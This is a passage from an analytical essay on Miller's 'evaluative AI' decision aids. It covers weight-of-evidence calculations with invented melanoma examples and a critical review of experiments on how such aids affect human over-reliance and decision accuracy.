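- see how good or bad each option would be for those affected (value);
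- weigh the options against each other on all of this (trade-offs);
- understand how the aid works and when it fails (understanding).

His ratings are as follows, where "partly" usually means that the support covers only the recommended option.

| | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | no | partly | partly | no | no | no |
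| Recommendation with explanation | no | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Recommendation from an interpretable model | no | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
| Cognitive forcing | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Evaluative AI | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The table contains one person's judgements of designs on paper, including his own, so it clarifies the proposal more than it supports it. The column of noes under value is perhaps its most useful part. Evidence for and against melanoma can help a clinician judge how likely it is, but not how likely it must be to justify removing the lesion. That threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate on a harmless mole.

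The "yes" for understanding is the rating most open to question. Miller expects existing methods, such as feature attributions, contrastive explanations and similar cases, to produce much of the evidence, so evaluative AI would share their problems. If LIME and SHAP disagree about whether colour counts for or against a diagnosis, the developer's choice of method could determine which column colour appears in, and the clinician would see no warning of this.

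### When it is meant to be used

Miller proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a human is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better when the stakes are low, time is short or there are a great many decisions to make. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields.

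These conditions exclude a bank that handles thousands of routine loan applications, though they might include an officer with a single difficult case, such as the applicant whose hospital stay caused her missed payments. They also exclude emergencies, which is awkward because Rudolph's trainees were dealing with emergencies.

Evaluative AI also helps only people who have a decision to make. Of the four people interested in the loan model, only the loan officer does. The other three still need other kinds of explanation, and Miller agrees that explainable AI is still useful for other purposes, including regulation and scientific discovery. His proposal therefore fits the thesis that explanations depend on the task and the user, even though his title sounds like an attack on the whole field.

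### Will people use the evidence?

People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, which Miller acknowledges is "a very real risk". He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows their natural decision process, while a recommendation interrupts it. The nutrition experiments offer some support, since people did use an explanation when they had no answer to copy. But a clinician who wants to save effort can still over-rely on the system without seeing a recommendation, for instance by choosing the diagnosis with the longest list of evidence in its favour.

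The method also takes more work, as Miller acknowledges. He says an aid can limit the work by showing only the likely hypotheses and the most important evidence, which leaves people less to consider than if they had no aid. Even so, he expects experiments to show that people choose less work and get worse results, which seems at odds with the show of hands for Prudence. He thinks designers may have to accept this drawback.

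The study he cites for people's dislike of effort is less discouraging than he suggests. He says that participants liked the forcing designs least, and they did rate these designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But when Buçinca and colleagues asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and immediate suggestions 3.78, which was not a significant difference. Working without AI scored lowest, at 3.13.

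The benefits may be greater for people who enjoy mental effort, though. Both research teams measured this personality trait, called need for cognition. In the explanation-only design of Gajos and Mamykina, people high in the trait had a learning gain of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the rest. An aid that requires even more thought could widen that difference, although professionals who are accountable for their decisions may behave differently from volunteers comparing meals.

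### Is a shortlist a recommendation?

The aid puts three of the seven diagnoses in bold, which amounts to recommending that the clinician disregard the other four. Miller answers that highlighting several options causes less fixation than highlighting one. He also suggests withholding the probabilities, because people might otherwise fixate on the most likely option. This addresses fixation within the shortlist, but he does not discuss what happens when the right diagnosis is missing from it. A clinician can question a wrong recommendation but may never consider a condition that the aid left out. When there are only two options, shortlisting is the same as recommending, because the shortlist can contain only one.

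The risk depends on how often the filter drops the right answer and whether people look beyond the shortlist. Miller's screen keeps all seven diagnoses visible, so clinicians can still consider those the filter drops. A developer can also measure how often the shortlist contains the right diagnosis before anyone uses the system. A longer shortlist is safer but gives the clinician more to read.

Miller also describes a design with no initial shortlist. The clinician explores the options and chooses one, and the aid intervenes only if its assessment differs strongly from hers, prompting her to consider the diagnoses it rates most likely. This avoids narrowing her view at the start. But it closely resembles the forcing design in which people answer first and then see the AI's suggestion, and that design produced no measurable learning in the nutrition experiments. The aid would also have to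 show her the evidence against its own suggestions to offer more than a delayed recommendation.

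## How can a machine compute evidence for and against a hypothesis?

An aid that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis has to show which side each finding supports, and should also show how strongly. Weight of evidence is a single number whose sign shows whether a finding counts for or against the diagnosis and whose size shows how much.

### A change in log odds

Let h be a hypothesis, such as "this lesion is a melanoma", and x a finding, such as an asymmetric shape. The weight of evidence that x provides for h is

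woe(h : x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

P(x | h) is how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. If the shape is twice as common in melanomas as in other lesions, its weight is log 2, or about 0.69 in natural logarithms. If it is equally common in both, its weight is zero, even if it looks alarming.

The definition comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each side after the finding:

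P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / P(x),

P(not h | x) = P(x | not h) P(not h) / P(x).

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x) and leaves odds, meaning the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after x = odds before x × [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log odds after the finding are the log odds before it plus the weight of evidence.

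The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, recalls in *Weight of Evidence* (1985) that Turing used this rule to break ciphers in 1941. They measured evidence in decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces the ratio itself to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

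Good also explains why the logarithm of this ratio is the right measure. He assumes that a weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, that the weight and the starting probability should determine the final probability, and that the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add together. Only the logarithm of the ratio meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

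*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed using weight of evidence to explain machine-learning models. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a general method. Few classifiers compute P(x | h), so the method usually has to estimate it. Software collects the classifier's predictions for many inputs and fits a second model of how the features are distributed within each predicted class. It does this only once, whereas LIME fits a new model for every prediction.

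### Strong evidence for the less likely answer

Suppose a clinic sees three kinds of lesion, with these invented frequencies, and a patient arrives with an asymmetric one.

| Diagnosis | Probability before | Chance of an asymmetric shape | Weight of evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.10 | 0.8 | +1.57 | 0.35 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.30 | 0.3 | +0.41 | 0.39 |
| Naevus (harmless mole) | 0.60 | 0.1 | −1.45 | 0.26 |

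For melanoma, "not h" is a mixture of carcinomas and naevi, in which an asymmetric shape has a probability of

(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.167.

The weight is log(0.8 / 0.167) = log 4.8 = 1.57. The odds of melanoma rise from 1/9 to 4.8/9, which is a probability of 0.35.

The shape is much stronger evidence for melanoma than for carcinoma, but carcinoma is still more probable because it was three times as common to begin with. Someone who saw only the weights would probably conclude that the lesion is a melanoma. Describing the weights in words can make this mistake more likely. In the tutorial for their tool, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues call a weight between 1.15 and 2.3 "substantial" and anything smaller "not worth mentioning". With those labels, the clinician would see "substantial" evidence for melanoma and evidence "not worth mentioning" for carcinoma, the most probable diagnosis.

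An aid can avoid this by also showing the base rates, the probabilities before the finding. The tool built by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues shows the starting odds next to the total weight. When ten machine-learning practitioners tried it, seven struggled with the idea of prior probabilities, and most of the ten ignored them or used them incorrectly in the tutorial. They did better in the main task, where they correctly answered questions for which base rates mattered. A clinician might find "six in ten lesions like this are harmless moles" easier to understand than log odds, though the study did not test such wording.

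Whether the clinician should treat the lesion as a carcinoma doesn't depend on this evidence alone. As Good says, a decision depends on both the final odds and how good or bad each outcome would be, and missing a melanoma can be fatal.

In the discussion printed with Good's survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that weights can seem to contradict each other. For example, two coin tosses might be linked so that they match only 10% of the time, with each coin equally likely to land either way. Once the first lands heads, "both are heads" and "the second is heads" are the same claim, with a probability of 10%. But the first toss was evidence for "both are heads", which rose from 5%, and against "the second is heads", which fell from 50%. Good replied that there is no contradiction, because a weight measures a change and the two claims started with different probabilities. His reply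 is convincing, but it also means that a column of weights alone doesn't show how probable a diagnosis is.

### What "not melanoma" contains

The weights are independent of base rates only when there are two possible answers. With three or more, "not h" is a mixture of the other hypotheses, and the makeup of that mixture depends on how common each of them is.

The carcinoma row shows how much this can matter. In the clinic, most lesions that are not carcinomas are naevi, which are rarely asymmetric, so the shape counts for carcinoma. Now suppose all three diagnoses are equally common. The other lesions are then half melanomas and half naevi, the chance of an asymmetric shape among them is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, and the weight for carcinoma becomes

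log(0.3 / 0.45) = −0.41.

The finding has moved to the other column, although nobody has learned anything new about carcinomas or asymmetric shapes. The sign changes once melanomas make up more than two-sevenths of the non-carcinoma lesions.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* derives the general formula. If the alternatives to A are B and C, with prior probabilities p₂ and p₃, and the evidence has probabilities e₂ and e₃ under them, then

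P(evidence | not A) = (p₂e₂ + p₃e₃) / (p₂ + p₃).

A reader's comment on the post gives a simpler case. If a coin lands heads, that is evidence against it being fair when the only alternative is a two-headed coin, but evidence for it being fair when the only alternative is a two-tailed coin.

This is a practical problem because developers often train on artificially balanced data. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested weights of evidence on people judging house prices and used 640 houses from each of three price bands. The skin-cancer tool *Visual Evaluative AI* was trained on 1,000 images for each of its seven diagnoses. Balancing helps a classifier learn rare classes, but it also makes rare diseases a much larger share of "not h" than they would be in a clinic. Before using such a tool, a hospital would have to recompute the weights with its own base rates.

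Another solution is to compare two diagnoses at a time. The shape's weight for melanoma over carcinoma is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and for carcinoma over naevus it is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10, whatever the base rates. Comparing pairs also fits van Fraassen's point that an explanation needs a contrast. Seven diagnoses make 21 pairs, which is too many to show at once, but a clinician deciding between two diagnoses needs only one pair. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by ruling out groups in stages, for instance showing first why a model favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favours flu over other viruses. Seven of their ten participants answered the questions about ruled-out classes accurately. However, each group combines several diseases, so the weight of evidence for a group depends on the base rates of the diseases within it.

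### When weights add up

In Good's simplest example, a die is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. Every six adds 3 decibans in favour of the loaded die, and every other number subtracts 1. The sum is exact because there are only two hypotheses and the rolls are independent under each.

For any two findings, the rule is

woe(h : x and y) = woe(h : x) + woe(h : y, given x).

The last term is the weight of y for someone who already knows x. It equals the ordinary weight of y if the two findings are independent both when h is true and when h is false. Otherwise, adding the ordinary weights can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an irregular border and an asymmetric shape always occur together. The border then adds nothing, and the total weight for melanoma is still 1.57. An aid that counted this weight twice would raise the probability of melanoma to 72% instead of 35%.

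People may not notice the mistake. Xie and Hayes (2022) asked participants to judge which of two urns some coloured balls came from, based on reports from several informants. In the first two experiments, participants' judgements generally did not depend on whether the informants had formed their views independently or had taken earlier reports into account. The study used informants' reports rather than findings on a screen, but a clinician who sees two long bars could easily make the same error.

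Adding weights can also fail when the findings are independent within every disease, as the naive Bayes models in these tools assume. Suppose a second finding has the same probabilities as the asymmetric shape: 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. By itself, each finding has a weight of +0.41 for carcinoma, so the sum is +0.81. But the correct weight for both together is

log[0.09 / 0.10] = −0.11,

where 0.09 is the chance of seeing both in a carcinoma, and 0.10 is the chance of seeing both in another lesion. The probability of carcinoma rises from 30% to 39% after the first finding, then falls to 28% after the second. The first finding helps carcinoma mainly by making a naevus unlikely. The main rival is then melanoma, which makes the second finding more probable than carcinoma does.

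The cause is again that "not h" mixes several hypotheses. Good notes that simple addition usually requires both h and its negation to be simple hypotheses, which "not carcinoma" isn't. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s. *Independence assumptions and Bayesian updating* (1985) restates a theorem by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan that, with more than two rival hypotheses, evidence satisfying both independence conditions could never change any probability. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* reports a counterexample by Glymour and shows that the theorem is false even when special cases like his are excluded. The conditions are therefore less restrictive than the theorem implied, but a developer can't assume they hold.

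Le and colleagues add up the features' separate weights for each hypothesis and note that, if the priors are equal, the hypothesis with the largest total is the most probable. This is true of the joint weight of all the features, but with three or more hypotheses, a sum of separate weights can put the wrong one first even with equal priors. A safer design would use the joint weight as the total and show the separate weights only as a rough guide to how each feature contributed.

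### Turning a feature down

A finding can have a large weight for a bad reason. Le and colleagues imagine a clinician looking at a skin image in which dense hair counts heavily towards a diagnosis, although the clinician knows that hair is irrelevant. They therefore multiply each weight by an importance γ, which the user chooses:

woe(h) = Σ γᵢ × woe(h | xᵢ).

Setting γ to 0 for hair removes it from the total. This lets clinicians use knowledge that the model lacks, without any retraining.

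Removing a feature entirely is compatible with Bayes' rule, because the result is the weight of the remaining evidence. Other values of γ are harder to justify. With γ = 2, the asymmetric shape would multiply the odds of melanoma by 4.8² = 23, as if the clinician had seen a second, independent asymmetric shape. With γ = 0.5, it would multiply them by the square root of 4.8. In both cases the total is no longer the log odds given what the clinician has seen, so it can't be converted into a probability. Using γ this way may also count a finding's importance twice, since the weight already reflects how well the finding separates the hypotheses.

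Some discounting may still be sensible. In the example of the border that always accompanies the asymmetric shape, setting γ = 0.5 for each feature gives the correct total of 1.57. But this corrects for overlap between the features, which a developer could estimate from data. Settings chosen by the clinician are easier to abuse, because someone who already favours melanoma can turn down whatever contradicts it. The column of contrary evidence is supposed to counter that habit. A tool could reduce this risk by having clinicians choose the settings before they see whether each feature supports or contradicts the hypothesis.

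### From pixels to concepts

Visual Evaluative AI first converts a skin image into a few concepts, because a clinician could not use a weight for every pixel. It does this in two ways, both starting from a network already trained to classify images.

The first method finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and compresses them into a small number of unnamed concepts, eight in the demonstration. The tool marks where a concept such as "Feature 3" appears in the patient's image and shows five annotated training images with the same feature. The second method uses 12 named concepts, such as "blue whitish veil" and "irregular streaks". For each one, the researchers took 50 images with it and 50 without it from another skin dataset, and used them to find the direction in the network's activity that separates the two groups.

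In both versions, a weight-of-evidence model replaces the network's classification layer. The user uploads an image and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows how much each concept counts for or against that diagnosis.

The researchers compared these versions with the original networks on 140 test images, 20 for each diagnosis. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

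| Network | Original | Eight unnamed concepts with weights | Twelve named concepts with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

The scores varied by roughly 5 to 8 points between runs, so the differences are small, and converting the images into concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. With ResNeXt50, five unnamed concepts were too few, but seven were enough to match a network that uses 2,048 internal features. Adding more, up to 40, did not help.

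*Visual Evaluative AI* concludes that the scores indicate the accuracy of the evidence. The scores support this only indirectly, because a classifier can reach the right diagnosis even if several of its weights are wrong in ways that cancel out. The named concepts also include opposites, such as regular and irregular streaks, so a model that assumes independence may count one observation twice. The whole dataset had only 75 images of one of the diagnoses, dermatofibroma. With 20 set aside for testing, most of its 1,000 training images must have been repeats or altered copies.

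The choice between the two versions also affects how well clinicians can check the evidence. A dermatologist can look for a blue-white veil and reject the evidence if there is none. With "Feature 3", they must first guess what the five examples have in common. The researchers left expert evaluation to future work.

### SHAP values in two columns

A developer who already has a classifier could split its SHAP values by sign into evidence for and against each hypothesis. For the asymmetric lesion, with the clinic's patients as the reference and shape as the only feature, each SHAP value is the change in probability, which is +0.25 for melanoma, +0.09 for carcinoma and −0.34 for naevus. The hypotheses fall in the same columns and the same order as with weights of evidence. SHAP also provides a starting probability, which is 0.10 for melanoma, and adding 0.25 gives the final 0.35.

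However, a change in probability is a poor measure of the strength of evidence. Good made this objection to philosophers who measured support by subtracting the old probability from the new one. By that measure, evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 75% is as strong as evidence that raises it from 75% to 100%, although the second requires proof. Applying SHAP to log odds instead of probabilities largely removes this problem.

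SHAP divides a prediction among the features, while weight of evidence compares how well the hypotheses account for a finding. The two methods can still agree. For logistic regression without interactions between features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that a feature's weight of evidence is its coefficient times its value, and that LIME would recover the same coefficients. In their tests, weights of evidence were at least as stable as LIME and SHAP under small changes to the input on all but one dataset, judged by closeness to the ideal value. But the tests used a naive Bayes classifier, which suits weights of evidence particularly well.

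SHAP is easier to apply to a complex classifier because it needs only the model's outputs, whereas the probabilities needed to calculate a weight of evidence are difficult to estimate for images or long records. But SHAP still has the faults described earlier, including its dependence on the reference cases. Changing those cases could turn a finding from evidence for a diagnosis into evidence against it. Weights of evidence seem the better choice when a diagnosis depends on a few findings that people can check and the hospital knows how common each finding is in each disease.

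### Evidence about the patient or the model?

When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain a black box, they fit their probabilities to the model's predictions rather than the true labels. The result is the weight of a finding for the hypothesis "the model predicts melanoma". That is what a developer looking for faults wants, but a clinician wants to know whether the patient has melanoma, and the finding's weight for that hypothesis can differ greatly if the model is wrong.

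Fitting the probabilities to the true labels can still produce misleading evidence. The classifier mentioned earlier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, and weights fitted to its predictions would correctly show that it relies on the watermark. Weights fitted to the true labels in the same collection would also count the watermark as strong evidence for a horse, because the horse pictures in that collection carry it. Only pictures from elsewhere would show that the watermark is worthless as evidence. Weights can therefore describe a model, a dataset or the world, and if a tool does not specify which, users may assume that they describe the world.

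Even accurate weights can favour the wrong answer in a particular case, because some melanomas look harmless. Le and colleagues use the term "deceptive evidence" for cases where an incorrect option has the strongest support, as happened in their house-price experiment. A clinician who confirms that the findings are present can still be misled by them.

### When a language model writes the arguments

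A language model could write the evidence for and against a hypothesis in ordinary sentences. In the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis another model had predicted. With only a few more prompts, it could also write the best case against that diagnosis and the best case for each alternative diagnosis.

A fluent model may be able to argue for anything. If it writes an equally convincing case for melanoma whether or not the patient has one, a convincing case has a weight of log 1 = 0. Any number of such arguments still adds up to zero, so a clinician would have no reason to favor the side with the longer column.

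Developers could measure how much weight a model's arguments deserve before anyone relies on them. They could have the model argue for melanoma on photographs with known diagnoses, and ask dermatologists who do not know the diagnoses to rate how convincing each argument is. If they found the argument convincing for 60% of the melanomas and 20% of the other lesions, a convincing argument would have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the weight would be about 0.09, and a convincing argument would barely help distinguish melanomas from other lesions.

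Another option is to compute the evidence first and have the language model only put it into words, as XstrAI does with SHAP scores. A tool could produce two columns from weights of evidence in the same way, and checking the text against the computed record should catch invented findings. But XstrAI's texts for patients often left it unclear whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, which would be a serious fault in a tool meant mainly to show which side each finding supports.

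A developer might also ask the language model for the probabilities themselves, such as how often a melanoma is asymmetric. Good suggested a way for people to test their own judgements that would work here too. The developer would ask the model for the odds of melanoma given two findings together, then for the odds given only one of them, and multiply the second answer by the factor for the other finding. If the result differs from the first answer, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The numbers could still be wrong even if they are consistent, so the developer would also have to compare them with patient records.

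## Does evaluative AI improve decisions?

Showing people evidence for and against each option is worthwhile only if it helps them make better decisions. At least four experiments have tested whether it does, on house prices, incomes, word puzzles and suspicious ships. The house-price experiment found a benefit, the income experiment found none, and the other two gave mixed results. All four recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

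### Three price bands

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among the three bands according to how likely each seemed. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about exactly six of them.

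Each person had one of three aids. The recommendation group saw the model's predicted band and the weights of evidence for that band, which showed how strongly each feature counted for or against it. The explanation-only group saw the same weights but wasn't told which band they referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could see the weights for all three bands but wasn't given a prediction.

The Brier score here is the squared gap between a person's confidence in the band they chose and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over the 12 houses.

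| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than the recommendation group (p = 0.016) and the explanation-only group (p = 0.003), and took no longer. But the improvement is small. Someone who always gave their chosen band a 50% probability would have scored 0.25, better than the average of any of the three groups. Participants were too confident, given how often the model failed on these houses.

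Unlike the recommendation, the hypothesis-driven aid hides the prediction and adds evidence about the other bands. The explanation-only group, which saw the same weights as the recommendation group but no prediction, helps to separate the effects of these two changes. Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by 20 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 23. Labelling the weights and adding those for the other bands then lowered under-reliance by 17 points and left over-reliance unchanged. So people copied fewer mistakes because they had no prediction to copy, and the extra evidence let them recover much of what the model got right.

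The explanation-only aid was strange, however, because its users saw that a house's age counted strongly in favour of something without knowing what. Le and colleagues suggest that explanations alone worked well in the nutrition experiments because they led more directly to the answer. A fourth group given both a recommendation and the evidence for all three bands would have been more informative, because it would show whether the recommendation needs to be removed.

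In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained each choice in writing. Le and colleagues ran it separately because giving reasons makes people think harder. For all but two of the houses, the hypothesis-driven group mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some noticed when the evidence was inconclusive. One wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable", which a single recommended band would not have shown.

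Using the evidence more does not always improve decisions. One house had sold for a high price, but its features all counted in favour of the medium band and strongly against the high one, so everybody chose medium. Hiding the recommendation did not protect people from this misleading evidence, because anyone could still see which answer it favoured.

### When a recommendation would do better

When a model is wrong half the time, any design that discourages people from copying its answers will look good. We can use the published rates to estimate roughly how accurate the model would have to be for showing its recommendation to work better than such a design.

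Let a be the share of cases in which the model is right. The share of cases with misplaced reliance of either kind is then

(1 − a) × over-reliance + a × under-reliance.

With the unrounded rates, this is 0.739(1 − a) + 0.178a for the recommendation and 0.533(1 − a) + 0.244a for the hypothesis-driven aid. The two are equal when

0.206(1 − a) = 0.066a,

which gives a = 0.76. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, the recommendation would produce less misplaced reliance. At the 50% in the experiment, the figures are 46% for the recommendation and 39% for the hypothesis-driven aid. At 90%, they are 23% and 27%.

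The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same as the model improves, but they would probably change, because people tend to follow an aid more when they find it is usually right. It also assumes a similar mix of cases. Le and colleagues picked half of the houses because the model was unsure about them, and real cases may be easier or harder.

The third assumption is that both mistakes are equally harmful. If following a wrong prediction is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to 90%. In the mole experiment, the AI was right on 83% of the photographs, which is above the original break-even point but below the new one.

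Sampling error makes the 76% break-even point more uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in under-reliance runs from about 1 to 12 points, and varying that difference alone across the interval moves the break-even point from 94% to 63%. The 76% figure illustrates that the better design depends on the model's accuracy, but it is too uncertain to use as a threshold for a real system.

### Agreement without a recommendation

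Two groups did not see the prediction, so they could not follow it. For these groups, Le and colleagues measured "agreement", which is how often people's choices matched the hidden prediction.

People may agree with a wrong prediction because of the evidence or by coincidence. Someone choosing bands at random would match a wrong prediction a third of the time. Someone choosing sensibly might match it more often, because a house that misleads the model may well mislead people too. The hypothesis-driven group matched 53% of the wrong predictions, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of that agreement came from the evidence. The evidence misled hardly anyone if unaided people would have matched 50%, but many if they would have matched only 35%.

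The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong predictions, used earlier for the mole experiment, is more informative. The recommendation group agreed with 82% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a gap of 8 points. The gap was 5 points for the explanation-only group and 22 for the hypothesis-driven group, which is the best result for evaluative AI in the study. But unaided people would have a gap too, since anyone who knows something about houses will agree with right answers more often than with wrong ones. The difference between the hypothesis-driven and recommendation groups may therefore have arisen because the evidence improved people's judgement or because the recommendation worsened it.

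The definition of over-reliance is also ambiguous. The text defines it as making the same choice as the model when the model is wrong, but the formula beside it also counts choosing a different wrong band. If the calculation followed the formula, people chose the right band in these cases 61% of the time with the hypothesis-driven aid, 54% with the recommendation and 52% with the explanation alone. If it followed the text, these figures are upper limits, and the true order of the groups is unknown.

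### Incomes above and below the median

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Jaroslaw Kornowicz (2024) included a group without AI help, which the house-price study lacked. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time. The AI was a logistic regression that correctly classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. Software sorted the model's SHAP values into evidence for and against a high income and displayed them as bar charts, with a text by the language model GPT-4o underneath.

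The evaluative AI group got no recommendation and saw evidence only after clicking one of two buttons, one for each side. The evidence-only group saw the same evidence without having to click.

| What people had | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
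| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Estimating 50% every time would score 0.25, and the AI's own probabilities scored 0.178. The differences between the groups' Brier scores were not significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations puts the evaluative group between 0.01 better and 0.07 worse than people with no AI.

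By the same calculation, it did 0.02 to 0.09 worse than showing people only the recommendation. This range excludes zero, but the difference may still be due to chance, because this pair was picked out as the most extreme of ten after the results were known, and each person made only four estimates. The comparison is worth repeating with more estimates per person.

Of the 91 people given evaluative AI, 57 (63%) opened both sides of the evidence in every round, and the rest skipped some or all of it. Most people who looked opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, so they probably didn't examine and think about one side before looking for reasons against it.

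Participants also described how they had made their decisions. Those with no AI mentioned 3.1 personal characteristics on average, and those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6, about as few as in the other AI groups. Kornowicz suspects that people with an AI left some of the thinking to it, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent. They may also have mentioned fewer characteristics because they had the AI to write about. There is no sign in the descriptions that people thought differently with evaluative AI than with the other kinds of AI support.

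### Same accuracy, different mistakes

The kind of mistake people make can change even when their average accuracy doesn't. Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a change in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they need before saying yes.

Two invented doctors each look at 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles.

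| | Melanomas flagged | Harmless moles flagged | Right answers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 84 | 50 | 134 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Doctor B | 50 | 16 | 134 | 1 | +0.5 |

Let H be the share of melanomas that a doctor flags (the hit rate) and F the share of harmless moles (the false-alarm rate). Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that Z(50%) = 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Then

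sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F),

criterion: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)].

Both doctors have a sensitivity of 1 and give the same number of right answers. But Doctor A misses 16 melanomas and Doctor B misses 50, because B needs stronger evidence before saying yes. A positive criterion means a person is cautious about saying yes, and a negative one means they say it readily.

Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. The puzzles came from a collection full of words that suggest false connections. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help. A second saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth, the hypothesis-driven group, explored the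 evidence without a recommendation.

The five groups did not differ significantly in Brier score or sensitivity. The hypothesis-driven group took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group given only a recommendation. People with recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. Compared with people who had no help, their criterion was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tool.

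An obvious compromise is to keep the recommendation and also let people explore the alternatives. The third of those figures shows that, in this experiment, the tool did not undo the shift that came with the recommendation.

With hypothesis-driven support, the criterion fell by only 0.09, which was not a significant difference from no help. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's own standard of evidence. That is less certain because the 95% intervals for the two designs overlap a good deal. The interval for the hypothesis-driven group runs from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.03, and the interval for the recommendation group from a fall of 0.31 to a fall of 0.07. The two designs may therefore differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

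Whether the shift is harmful depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The statistical model's baseline for the criterion was 1.16, which is extremely cautious. At that baseline, someone with a sensitivity of 1 finds only 25 of every 100 themes that are present and reports 5 of every 100 that are absent. A fall of 0.34 raises these numbers to 37 and 9. If puzzles with and without the theme are equally common, this person finds 12 more themes for every 4 or 5 extra false alarms, so the shift is harmful only if a false alarm is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a miss.

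Benk and Miller introduce their task with forensic analysts looking for a suspect, where a false alarm may mean accusing an innocent person. Most people would think that much more than 2.7 times as bad as missing a match. For melanoma, a miss is worse than a false alarm, and a doctor as reluctant to diagnose it as these participants were to declare a match would be dangerous. Calling the shift a "hidden bias" assumes that the unaided threshold was the right one. The experiment shows that recommendations can move the threshold, which is useful for designers to know, but whether the change is desirable depends on the use.

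A lower average criterion could also reflect reasonable use of advice. Someone who knows that the AI is right 70% of the time should need less other evidence to conclude that a theme is present after a "present" recommendation, and more after an "absent" one. A single criterion for each person combines the two situations. Calculating a separate criterion for each type of recommendation would show whether people were weighing the advice or had become more willing to say yes whatever the AI recommended.

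The paper also claims that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. However, its participants were lay people, and "expertise" meant their knowledge of the task. This knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, which is a result about how cautious knowledgeable people are in general. Testing whether knowledge protects against the influence of a recommendation requires comparing the size of the shift in people who know more and people who know less. Even that comparison would only cover word puzzles, and professionals who search evidence for a living might behave differently.

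### Where is the ship going?

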